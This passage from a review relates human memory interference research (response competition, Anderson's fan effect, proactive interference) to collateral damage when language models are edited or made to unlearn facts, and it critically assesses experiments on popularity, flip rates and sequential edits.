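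Part of this comes from ranking correct answers against each other. In a larger test of 1,000 edits per model, 23 percent succeeded without damaging any answer for that relation. When Lai and colleagues excluded other known correct answers from the ranking, the figure rose to about 55 percent. The editing method also matters. Changing the numbers for Curie to lower the competing answers displaced far fewer answers to the same query, but it disturbed some facts directly and lifted the target into the top ten only about a fifth of the time.

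A language model also ranks possible answers, by probability, so the same thing could happen in one. Suppose a model gives *physicist* a weight of 6, *chemist* 1 and all other answers 3 in total, so *physicist* has a 60 percent chance. If an edit raises *chemist* to 10, the chance of *physicist* falls to 32 percent although its weight is still 6. For questions with one correct answer, the rival would be the answer the update taught, such as "I don't know". Lai and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't show how often it happens in language models.

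### Competition or similar gradients

A simpler explanation for Chang and Lee's finding is that questions with similar wording may produce similar gradients, so a step that changes one answer changes the others, without any competition between answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support. It compared the gradients of TOFU questions asking for an author's full name with those of name questions about different authors and of other questions about the same authors. The gradients were much closer for the name questions about different authors. They were measured after unlearning, so the result doesn't establish that they were already that close beforehand.

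They also separated the stock phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name. Unlearning suppressed the stock phrases more than the name. Answers about other authors use the same phrases, so this alone could damage those answers. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the forget set, the model kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain. However, unlearning also reached its target in fewer steps with varied wording, and a shorter run does less harm regardless of wording.

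Chang and Lee's gradient analysis adds little. They found that gradients grew in size faster for questions with the same form as those they were unlearning. But the first-order rule depends on whether two gradients point the same way, and larger gradients mostly confirm that the model is getting worse at those questions.

The comparison between methods also supports the plainer account. Gradient ascent and NPO make an answer less likely without teaching a replacement, so they create no obvious competing answer. Training toward "I don't know" creates one for every question of that form. If competition caused the extra loss, "I don't know" training should show more of it, but its extra loss was 3 points, compared with 8 for gradient ascent and 9 for NPO. The test isn't decisive, because the other neighbors had already lost more than 70 percent under "I don't know" training, which left less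 room for a difference.

Gradient similarity doesn't fully explain the damage. Huang and colleagues found only a weak link between the two, though this may be because the editors they studied calculate most of the weight change from keys rather than by following the gradient. In Lai and colleagues' models, a comparable measure of overlap had correlations of only −0.18 and −0.16 with damage. Competition can also occur without showing up in gradient overlap. But for language models, the published results on shared wording give no reason yet to prefer competition over similar gradients as an explanation.

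Osgood's surface can't show whether an answer was lost to competition from a rival or weakened by the update, because it has nearly the same form as the gradient rule. The probabilities that unlearning studies usually report fall in both cases. The lost answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, would be more useful. If the cause is competition, that logit should hold steady while a rival's rises, most wrong answers should be the rival, and the original answer should return when the rival is ruled out. If the update weakened the answer, its logit should fall relative to those of unrelated wrong answers.

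A second test would separate the effects of wording and meaning. After unlearning "When was X born?", an experimenter could compare the damage to questions about other people's dates of birth, phrased to have little gradient overlap with the forget set, with the damage to "Where was X born?", which has nearly the same wording but asks about a different relation. If the birth dates suffer more, the shared cue is probably the relation, but if the birthplaces do, it is probably mostly the wording.

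## Facts with many connections: the fan effect

Response competition implies that a fact can be at risk because many other facts are attached to the same concept, regardless of how closely it resembles an update. In the 1970s the psychologist John Anderson counted the facts attached to a concept and called that number the concept's fan. If the fan effect he found in people also occurs in language models, a developer could estimate how easily an update will damage a fact by counting the fact's connections beforehand.

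### Anderson's experiment

In an experiment Anderson published in 1974, people memorized 26 sentences that each put a person in a place. Anderson (1983) gives four examples: a doctor is in the bank, a fireman is in the park, a lawyer is in the church, and a lawyer is in the park. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. In these examples, the doctor and the bank have a fan of 1, and the lawyer and the park have a fan of 2.

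After learning the sentences, participants saw test sentences and decided as fast as they could whether they had studied each one. The false sentences recombined people and places they had studied, such as "a doctor is in the park". Participants took 1.11 seconds on average to recognize a studied sentence when the person and the place both had a fan of 1, and 1.36 seconds when both had a fan of 3. Rejecting a false sentence took 1.20 seconds at fan 1 and 1.47 seconds at fan 3.

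Participants had learned all the sentences to a similar standard, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the extra quarter of a second. They had also seen the word "lawyer" more often than "doctor", which one might expect to help.

### The ACT-R account

Anderson explained the result with ACT-R, a computer model of human thought in which each memory has a level of activation. Reading "lawyer" and "park" sends activation to every fact attached to either word. Each word has a limited amount to send, so the more facts it has, the less each one receives. The strength of the association between concept j and fact i is

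S_ji = S − ln(fan_j),

where S is the maximum strength. The activation of the fact is

A_i = B_i + Σ W_j · S_ji.

Here B_i is the base level, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used the fact, and W_j is concept j's share of attention. The time to retrieve the fact is F · e^(−A_i), where F converts activation into seconds.

In 1999 Anderson and Lynne Reder fitted these equations to the original data. They set B to zero, since practice was about equal, and gave the person and the place a weight of one third each. The remaining third goes to the word "in", which appears in every sentence and so doesn't help identify any one of them. Their estimates were 1.45 for S, 0.613 seconds for F, and 0.845 seconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key. The table shows the calculation for cases where the person and the place have the same fan.

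| Fan of both | Association strength | Activation | Retrieval time | Predicted response | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 0.23 s | 1.08 s | 1.11 s |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.37 s | 1.22 s | 1.20 s |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.48 s | 1.33 s | 1.36 s |

Increasing the fan from 1 to 3 multiplies the retrieval time by 3^(2/3), or about 2.08, whatever the values of S and F. Activation falls with the logarithm of the fan, so each additional fact reduces it less than the one before. Going from 100 facts to 300 reduces activation by the same amount as going from one to three.

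It isn't obvious which facts to count. In an experiment, the researcher decides how many facts a participant learns about the lawyer, but people already know a good deal about lawyers. Kwok, West and Kelly applied ACT-R to overlapping sets of facts in *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, but their results left open which memories determine the effect. The problem is worse for a language model, which was trained on an unknown number of facts about almost everything.

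### One situation or several

Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks proposed that people organize facts into mental models of situations. A potted plant, a pay phone and a bench can all be in the same hotel, so three facts about one hotel fit into a single scene. Facts that place a pay phone in a hotel, a laundromat and a library require three scenes, because a pay phone stays in one place. A person looking for a fact has to search through the scenes, so extra facts should slow retrieval only when they create extra scenes.

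*Mental Models and the Fan Effect* (Radvansky and Zacks, 1991) tested this in three experiments. People retrieved facts about several objects in one location faster than facts about one object in several locations, and the number of objects in a single location had no effect. Later work reversed the pattern by using places that hold only one person, such as a telephone booth or a tanning bed. People then seemed to organize the facts around a person who moved between places, and the number of places linked to a person mattered less than the number of people linked to a place.

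Anderson and Reder replied that ACT-R could explain these differences through the attention weights. If people attend more to the object than to the location, W is larger for the object, and so is the object's fan effect. Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, disputed this explanation. Nobody had controlled what participants attended to, so each side could infer the focus it needed from the results.

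A 2004 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University did control it. One group of students learned 28 facts organized by person, with a photograph of each person, and answered only questions about where each person had been. Another group learned the facts organized by place, using positions on a grid. In both groups, the concept that organized the facts had the larger fan effect, whereas it should have had the smaller one if organizing facts into one model removes the effect. In the group that focused on people, each additional fact about a person added 98 milliseconds to response time, and each additional fact about a place added 63. In the group that focused on places, the increases were 118 milliseconds for a fact about a place and 73 for a fact about a person.

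The place group is the better test, because several people in one stadium form a single situation, whereas one lawyer in three places does not. Its result counts against the situation-model account, at least for facts that people learn by drill. But the result doesn't explain why Radvansky and Zacks found no fan effect for several objects in one location, since ACT-R predicts some fan effect whenever a concept has any weight.

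The dispute affects what to measure in a language model. The number of facts about an entity is a reasonable first measure if Anderson is right, but if Radvansky is right, it matters whether those facts belong together. Wu and colleagues found that models lose facts from one intertwined paragraph together, which is a reason to take Radvansky's view seriously, though the finding concerns damage rather than retrieval.

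### Fan effects in language models

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* as the first investigation of the effect in language models. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether a question is easy or hard, so response time is not a useful measure. The researchers instead gave a model a list, asked whether an item was on it, and recorded the probability it gave to the words "present" and "absent".

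In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues used typicality as a stand-in for fan. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and earlier work with a computer model of categorization had treated the fan effect as a special case of typicality. Each list contained half the members of a category such as birds, and the typicality ratings came from a 1975 study of people. They tested RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and SOLAR. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that an item was absent from the list when it was a typical member of the category. The other four models showed no significant correlation, although Llama-3 tended slightly in the same direction.

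The effect appeared only for absent items. When the item was on the list, Mistral gave higher probabilities to typical items, which is the opposite of a fan effect, and SOLAR showed no consistent pattern. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can find an item that is on the list, so there is no uncertainty for fan to affect. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the unexpected results, and people show the fan effect for true sentences as well as false ones.

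Their other experiment, run only on Mistral and SOLAR, recreated Anderson's design by putting a list of 26 sentences in the prompt, each pairing an occupation with a place. For pairs that weren't on the list, both models became less confident that the pair was absent as the occupation's fan grew. The place's fan had a weaker effect in the same direction in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs that were on the list, none of the correlations was significant.

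This is weak evidence for a general effect. SOLAR was built from Mistral, so the two positive results aren't independent. Roberts and colleagues also excluded answers with probabilities below cutoffs they chose by looking at the data. They acknowledge that the effects may be small compared with the probabilities themselves, and that it is unclear whether fan ever causes a model to give a wrong answer.

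A later study, *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), found a larger effect. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani first gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 person-location pairs, and its accuracy fell from 99.1 percent at fan 1 to 91.5 percent at fan 2. They then varied the fan from 1 to 20, using made-up names for objects and locations so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each of the five runs had 980 studied pairs and 980 recombined ones, in random order. They compared the results with two older experiments on people, by Reder and Ross (1983) and by Wickelgren and Corbett (1977).

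| Who took the test | Fan | Studied pairs accepted | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 → 20 | 97.0% → 98.8% | 16.9% → 52.5% |
| People, Reder and Ross | 1 → 4 | no consistent decline | 9% → 22% |
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett | 1 → 2 | 98% → 90% | 3% → 7% |

GPT-4.1 still recognized the studied pairs, but at higher fans it also accepted false combinations of familiar parts, about half of them by fan 20. Cao and colleagues point out that this conflicts with ACT-R, in which a larger fan weakens the link to the studied fact. The model's evidence for studied pairs instead rose slightly. The researchers think a different family of memory theories fits better, in which a test item feels familiar to the extent that it matches everything studied. On these theories, a name studied in twenty pairs feels familiar in any combination. The effect didn't grow steadily with fan, since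 fan 1 and fan 2 hardly differed in the larger experiment.

False acceptances also rose from 12.7 percent at the start of the test to 64.9 percent at the end, as the prompt filled up with earlier questions. Cao and colleagues mixed the fan levels throughout the test, so this increase doesn't explain the effect of fan, but it does suggest that fan is one of several kinds of crowding that make false combinations look true.

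All these experiments put the facts in the prompt, where a model can look them up, whereas unlearning and editing change the weights. Even in the typicality experiment, which relies on what the models learned about birds in training, the questions are about a list in the prompt. The experiments therefore don't show whether a fact stored in the weights is weaker when there are many other facts about its subject.

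### Why practice and fan point in opposite directions

The fan effect gives an ambiguous prediction for updates, because well-known subjects have many facts and people also write about those facts often. France has a very large fan, so on ACT-R's account its link to Paris should be weak, and a small disturbance might let another answer overtake it. But a language model's training text also repeats many times that Paris is the capital of France, which should strengthen the link. Anderson could ignore practice because he kept it about equal across sentences, whereas training text repeats some facts much more often than others.

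ACT-R can be used to compare the effects of practice and fan. If the timing of practice is similar, the base level B rises with the logarithm of the amount of practice. Suppose one fact has had ten times as much practice as another, and its subject has ten times the fan. The extra practice raises its activation by ln 10, or about 2.3. The extra fan lowers it by a third of that, about 0.8, because the subject has a weight of one third. The more practiced fact therefore has an activation about 1.5 higher than the other. Its subject would need a thousand times the fan of the other fact's subject to cancel the effect of ten times the practice.

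With the published weights, the benefit of practice should therefore usually outweigh the fan effect, and popular facts should be less prone to damage. This calculation extends a theory of how quickly people recognize sentences to damage in language models, an extension that neither ACT-R's developers nor the studies of model updates make. A fact that is easy to retrieve may also be easy to change.

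The gradient account of damage contains a similar conflict. A well-practiced fact should be fairly safe because its gradient is close to zero, but a fact that shares structure with many others overlaps with more of the updates a developer might make. Well-connected facts would then be more exposed, meaning more likely to be near an update, without being more fragile, meaning more easily damaged by one. If one fact has 500 neighbors and another has five, an update to a randomly chosen fact is 100 times as likely to target a neighbor of the first, even if such an update would damage both equally. To test fragility, an experimenter has to compare facts at the same distance from an update.

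### Do well-connected facts break more often?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities and checked the facts against Wikidata. They then fine-tuned models on false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. For each false fact, they used 150 questions and answers stating it and 500 unrelated questions and answers to limit wider damage. They looked for damage to facts up to five links away in the graph, whereas RippleEdits tests facts that have a chosen logical relation to the edit.

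Zhang and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of facts that a model answered correctly before the update and incorrectly afterwards. They tested four recent models: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In all four, popular facts flipped more often than unpopular ones. Popular neighbors also flipped more often, whether the update concerned a popular fact or a rare one. This is the opposite of what an account based on practice predicts.

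This finding may be important for developers, but it doesn't directly test the fan effect, though it may seem to support it. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph that point to the same answer. For a question about which country Lyon is in, they count the facts that lead to France. Fan in Anderson's sense would be the number of facts about Lyon, because Lyon is the cue. In Anderson's experiment, the person and the place were both in the test sentence, so both could act as cues, but a model answering an open question doesn't see the answer beforehand. ACT-R has no mechanism that weakens a link because many other cues lead to the same answer.

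There are at least two other explanations. One is that a model can get popular answers right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the home country of 60 out of 100 American companies and answers "United States" for the other 40. All 100 count as known before the update, and 40 of them flip if the update changes the model's default guess. Suppose the model also knows the home country of 60 out of 100 Estonian companies. Its default guess is wrong for the other 40, so the experiment excludes them, and none of the remaining 60 needs to flip. The popular facts would then look much more fragile, even though the model's real knowledge of both groups was equally secure.

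The other explanation is shared question form. The most popular answers in a graph like this are likely to be ones such as countries, which answer many questions with nearly the same wording. Chang and Lee's results suggest why training a model 150 times to give a wrong country could change its answers to other country questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for surface similarity and found a correlation of only 0.05 between similarity and flipping across about 139,000 pairs. But they compared the names of the entities, which Chang and Lee removed from the questions to measure form. Questions about which countries Lyon and Nagoya are in, for example, have almost identical wording even though the names are different.

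Distance could also contribute. Facts nearer to the updates flip more often, and the comparison of popular and unpopular facts pools all five distances. If popular facts tended to be nearer, they would flip more often for that reason alone.

Zhang and colleagues also report that updating a popular fact spreads more errors than updating a rare one, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B, but the figures for that model in their appendix don't match this. Without any protection, and with ten updates of each kind, the average flip rate was 80.5 percent after updates to popular facts, 77.1 percent after updates to average ones and 85.1 percent after updates to rare ones. Rare facts have few close neighbors, so their flip rate for facts one link away is unreliable. Leaving out facts at that distance still gives 81 percent for rare facts and 78 percent for popular ones. The claim that popular facts are more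 often damaged by updates to other facts therefore has better support than the claim that updating them does more damage.

These flip rates are very high. In the same set of runs, 93.9 percent of facts one link from the update flipped, as did 74.6 percent of facts five links away. A loss this large that declines so little with distance looks more like general damage than interference between neighboring facts. Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check for general collapse, but a model could pass that check and still lose much of what it knows about less familiar subjects. Because so many answers changed, the popularity result may partly reflect which answers a badly disrupted model tends to give by default.

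Their proposed remedy offers some indirect evidence. During the update, they penalized the model for changing its outputs on 100 anchor prompts from parts of the graph unconnected to the updated facts. The average flip rate in Qwen3.5-9B fell from 79.8 percent to 68.0 percent with popular anchors, 71.6 percent with rare anchors and 74.7 percent with randomly chosen ones. Popular anchors were also best in all four tests on two public benchmarks, including against anchors chosen for their similarity to the updated questions. This makes popularity useful for choosing anchors. But if popularity itself explained the benefit, random anchors should have done better than rare ones, because they were more popular on average. In one benchmark test, random anchors raised the flip rate from 9.3 to 35.1 percent, so results from single batches of updates vary a lot.

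### Editing a popular fact

Earlier work on editing found that popular facts resist change. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) edited facts in Llama-2 and checked whether the new answer survived a rephrased question. It measured a fact's popularity in three ways: monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between the subject and the answer. The link count is close to Anderson's fan because it counts facts attached to the cue.

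They used ROME and MEMIT, two methods that make targeted changes to the feed-forward layers. When they asked the original question, the edits nearly always worked, even for popular facts. With rephrased questions, success fell as popularity rose. For ROME, success on popular facts was below average by around 14 percent when popularity was measured by page visits, 21 percent by links and 9 percent by paths. For MEMIT, the figures were 11, 13 and 7 percent. The number of links had the strongest association with failure under both methods.

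One explanation is practice. A model trained on many wordings of a fact may have many ways of producing the old answer, and an edit made with a few prompts changes only some of them. Ma and colleagues found that models also recall popular facts better before any edit, although most of the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3.

Fan can also explain the result, though less obviously. In ACT-R, a new fact attached to a concept with a large fan gets a weak association, just as the old facts do. An edited fact about a famous person has many competing facts and almost no practice, so it should be hard to retrieve from an unfamiliar prompt. The old fact has the same competition but far more practice. Both accounts therefore predict resistance to editing, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

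Popular facts can resist being edited and still change when a developer edits something else. Ma and colleagues tested whether edits produced the new answer, and didn't measure collateral damage by popularity. They also measured popularity mainly by the subject of the fact, while Zhang and colleagues measured it by the answer. Both studies replaced facts with false statements, so neither shows whether popular facts are harder to unlearn.

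Standard editing tests probably understate how hard popular facts are to change. Ma and colleagues found that the subjects in two common editing benchmarks mostly had Wikipedia pages with hundreds to a few thousand visits a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets often had tens of thousands. Even when given examples, Llama-2 could recall only 57 percent of the original facts in one of the editing benchmarks, so many of the edits probably didn't have to overcome an answer the model already knew.

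### Fan has not been separated from frequency

"Popularity" covers several quantities in these studies. For the fact that Lyon is in France, they are:

| Quantity | What it counts | Who compared it with the effects of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fan of the cue | facts about Lyon | Ma and colleagues, for success of the edit |
| Connections of the answer | facts that lead to France | Zhang and colleagues, for collateral damage |
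| Public attention to the cue | visits to Lyon's Wikipedia page | Ma and colleagues, for success of the edit |
| Practice of the fact | statements in the training text that Lyon is in France | neither |

Anderson's experiment varied the fan while keeping practice of each fact about equal. The experiments with lists in the prompt also do this, since each fact appears once. Neither study of updates kept practice equal. Ma and colleagues analyzed links and page visits separately, so the apparent effect of links could be an effect of fame, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how popular an entity is rather than how often a whole fact appears, and that the type of relation may also matter.

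Their graph contains entities that could help separate the effect of connections from that of frequency. The correlation between an entity's number of incoming facts and its frequency in a large sample of Wikipedia was only 0.41. ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language each had at least 15 facts pointing to them but appeared only once in the sampled text. Comparing such entities with equally rare ones that have few connections would show whether connections matter when frequency is low. Zhang and colleagues used these cases to argue that the two measures differ, but didn't compare the entities' flip rates.

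Invented facts would allow a cleaner comparison. An experimenter could teach a model one fact about some people and ten about others, state each fact either five times or fifty, and then remove or edit something else. If fan matters, facts about the people with ten should be damaged more at both levels of practice. If only practice matters, the number of facts per person should make no difference when each fact is repeated equally often. The experimenter would also have to vary how many people share an answer, because there is already evidence of collateral damage for that kind of popularity.

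## Earlier learning, repeated updates and proactive interference

A well-practiced fact may survive an update to something else, but it can also interfere when a developer tries to replace it. The corresponding effect in people is called proactive interference. MacLeod traces its study to John Bergström, who in 1893 had people sort 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each. When they sorted the same cards again with the piles rearranged, they took considerably longer and often put cards where the old piles had been. A second deck with different words caused almost no slowdown, so tiredness wasn't the reason.

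The effect received little attention until 1957, when Benton Underwood used it to explain why experiments disagreed so much about how quickly people forget. He compared studies in which people recalled a list 24 hours after learning it, looking at how many other lists they had learned first. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned no other list recalled 70 to 80 percent, while those who had learned 20 earlier lists recalled about 20 percent. Underwood concluded that psychologists had overestimated the rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because they kept testing people who had already learned many lists. His figures come from different experiments, but he and a colleague had also found in a single 1950 study that recall fell as the number of earlier lists rose.

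Changing the subject matter largely removes proactive interference. In 1963 Delos Wickens and his colleagues gave people a few items at a time, distracted them briefly and asked them to recall the items. Recall got worse from trial to trial while the material stayed similar, and recovered when the material changed. Psychologists call this recovery "release from proactive interference". *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2020) reports that switching from fruits to professions produces more release than switching from fruits to vegetables.

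In a 1972 experiment, people studied three sets of outdoor games and then a set of indoor games. They recalled the last set better only if the experimenters told them about the change, but this helped even when they were told only after studying the words. The words must therefore have been in memory already, and people needed a better cue to find them.

Kliegl and Bäuml describe two compatible explanations for proactive interference. The first is response competition, in which people recall the new answer less well the more they practiced the old one, and better the more they practiced the new one. The second is that people remember both answers but lose track of which list each came from. Learning the two lists three days apart reduces the interference, which supports the second explanation.

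These findings suggest two predictions about model updates, though the psychologists did not make them. First, old knowledge should intrude on new responses. A model edited to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami should sometimes still name Paris Saint-Germain, and a model trained to refuse a question should sometimes still answer it, especially if it had learned the old answer well. Second, interference should build up over a series of similar updates and ease when the topic changes.

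The second prediction needs care because Underwood's result concerns the newest list. The matching result in a model would be that the fiftieth edit works less well than the first did when it was new. If the fiftieth edit damages the first, that is retroactive interference. A falling average over all fifty edits could come from either proactive or retroactive interference.

### Competing values in a prompt

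Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference using text in a prompt. They showed models a stream in which 46 categories each received between 3 and 400 values, such as Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat for visual art. They then asked for the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 updates to 40 lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy and, with one exception, fell to zero by 400 updates. The largest models' accuracy fell less.

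The errors are consistent with intrusion. With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and at the heaviest loads models also gave values that had never appeared.

The length of the stream alone doesn't explain the decline. Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100 percent when asked about two categories and below 5 percent when asked about all 46. However, this changed how many answers the model had to give, while the number of rival values for each answer stayed the same.

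People do better than models on comparable tasks. Their accuracy levels off after a certain number of updates, and being allowed to forget helps them. MacLeod describes a 1965 experiment in which people who were allowed to forget 10 of 20 items remembered the other 10 considerably better than people who had to remember all 20. When Wang and Sun told models to forget the earlier values, accuracy at 100 updates improved by less than 10 points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction.

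Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted an invented exchange in which a user asks for the current values and receives an answer, so that the remaining updates looked like a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. This resembles release from proactive interference, because a clearer boundary helped even though the old values were still in the prompt.

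In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj compared the two directions of interference. They gave models a similar stream, then asked for either the first value or the latest. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy across 39 models fell from 94 to 25 percent for the first value and from 94 to 3 percent for the latest.

On a score that combines all the loads, every model did worse at recalling the latest value than the first, which means proactive interference was stronger than retroactive. The average gap was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps. In people tested soon after learning, retroactive interference is usually stronger. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because some of the published scores are inconsistent. For example, GPT-5 and o1 have the same combined score for first values, although at the heaviest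 load GPT-5 recalled 38 percent of them and o1 recalled all of them.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because every later word in a prompt can draw on it. They proposed this after seeing the results and didn't examine the models' attention. Even if they are right, their explanation is about how models read a prompt. As in the fan experiments, all the values were still in the text, and the model only had to select one. An edit changes the weights and leaves no list showing which answer came first.

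So there is little reason to expect the same asymmetry after weight updates. Results from early networks suggest the opposite, since McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its first list before it had learned any of the second. The same experimental design can still be used with weight updates. A researcher could edit the same fact several times, ask for the original and latest answers, and check whether each wrong answer is an earlier value or something unrelated.

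No published study appears to have done this with edited weights. The closest result is from Ma and colleagues, who found that edits to popular facts often fail when someone rewords the question. But a count of failed edits doesn't show whether the model went back to the old answer or gave a third one.

### When repeated edits start to fail

There is more evidence on the second prediction, because developers often need to make many updates. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports results for up to 100 medical edits made one after another. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, worked well for single edits but had almost no accuracy left after 50 to 100. AlphaEdit still performed moderately well after 100. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits under every method, and on the Qwen3-VL models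 it was near zero by 250 edits for two fine-tuning methods.

These counts depend on the editing method, so they don't establish a fixed capacity. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance eventually declined with every method, but at different points. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared two ways of making 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Editing remained effective when the method calculated all the changes together, but was far less effective when it made them one at a time. The number of new facts therefore can't explain the failure by itself. Similarly, McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn both lists if it trained on them together.

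*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives what happens in a single layer when edits arrive in sequence. After n edits, the output for edit j is off by

Σ s_ij · Λ_i, summed over every later edit i, from j + 1 to n.

Here s_ij is the overlap between the keys of the two edits, and the vector Λ_i gives the direction and size of the later change. Suppose three later edits each have an overlap of 0.1 with the first and push the output by one unit in the same direction. The first edit's output is then off by 0.3, or by 0.1 if one of the three pushes the opposite way.

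In this calculation, the last edit has no error, however many edits came before it. The interference is purely retroactive, meaning that later edits disrupt earlier ones. Models show the reverse pattern with values in a prompt, where earlier values interfere with recall of later ones. Results on vision-language models partly agree with the calculation. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* compared the first and last quarters of the edits after a long sequence. Under the three methods that fine-tune the model, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones.

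Another method, WISE, scored about equally badly on both. Earlier edits may have made new ones harder to learn, which would be proactive interference, but WISE might also have been poor at making these edits from the start. Testing each edit immediately after making it would distinguish between these explanations. If later edits scored worse than earlier ones on that test, the result would be much closer to Underwood's.

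Whether errors add up or cancel depends on the directions of the changes. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), early edits to multimodal models changed a varied set of weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. Even edits far apart in the sequence overlapped noticeably. That would make errors add up, as in the example where the first edit is off by 0.3.

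Repeated edits can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link this to the directions in a weight matrix that have the largest effect on its output. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and general performance declines as this happens. When Zhang and colleagues protected the directions, models kept substantially more of their general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. This kind of damage could build up even if no two edits were similar, so a decline over a long sequence of edits doesn't by itself show interference between memories.

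### Successive unlearning requests

Damage from unlearning also accumulates over repeated requests. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, a single request often reduces a model's general performance by much more than 3 percent. If each request removed just 3 percent of the remaining performance, 20 requests would leave about 54 percent of the original.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sequences in *FIT to Forget*. They trained models on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts, then sent up to 300 requests to remove some of those texts. With gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's performance had declined rapidly by 25 requests. The table gives their score for retained knowledge, which is 1 when the model does as well on that knowledge as a model that never learned the removed texts, while 0.5 can mean it does half as well.

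| Method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed outputs | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| FIT, their own method | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

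The two models failed at very different points, and on Llama-3-8B, the results of gradient ascent with training on retained text improved as requests continued. This repeated training probably repaired some of the early damage. Underwood's participants, by contrast, didn't keep practicing what they were about to recall.

A general test could also miss much of the loss. After 300 requests, NPO had reduced the Llama model's retained-knowledge score to 0.09, but the model still scored 58.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 66.0 percent for the model that never learned the removed texts. The retained texts were recently learned and similar in kind to the removed ones, whereas most of the knowledge MMLU tests was neither. The greater loss of retained knowledge could therefore come from similarity, weaker learning or both.

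In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model unlearn five groups of TOFU's invented authors in turn, using NPO with training on retained data. The model already gave much lower probabilities to the answers about a later group before any request targeted that group. Unlearning the group then harmed general performance more than unlearning it from the original model did, even when both runs reached a similar level of forgetting.

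Gradient ascent in logistic regression shows why this can happen. The size of a step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer to be removed. If earlier requests have lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, the first step is five times as large. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a related result, that unlearning a dataset changes this kind of model more if a correlated dataset has already been unlearned.

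Earlier learning affected later learning here, but not in the way Underwood found. Earlier requests made the next group easier to forget, and unlearning it at full strength anyway caused the extra harm. A developer could measure what the model still knows before each request and adjust the strength. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method does something similar by setting weaker training targets for material the model has partly forgotten.

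### Do similar updates do more harm?

Neither of these unlearning experiments compares similar requests with dissimilar ones, but *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* does so for model editing. The paper applies a fixed number of MEMIT edits to GPT-J, with one, two or three edits per subject. The more edits each subject received, the fewer edits succeeded, while performance on neighboring subjects and general perplexity barely changed.

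The same researchers then compared sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences where they didn't. The first edit scored much lower when the last one was about the same subject. ROME, MEMIT and a related method all calculate an edit's key mainly from the subject's name, so two facts about one person have nearly identical keys. The later edit then changes the output for both. This matches Osgood's surface, though only part of the cue has to be the same.

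Later learning can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT also did worse with several edits per subject when it made them all at once. That part of the result looks as much like a fan effect as like interference over time. Three other editing methods showed little sensitivity to shared subjects, but they were less effective overall, so their performance had less room to fall. Methods can also reduce the problem without removing it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces an editor for several facts about one subject, but the editor's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B still fell from 67.3 percent after 20 edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

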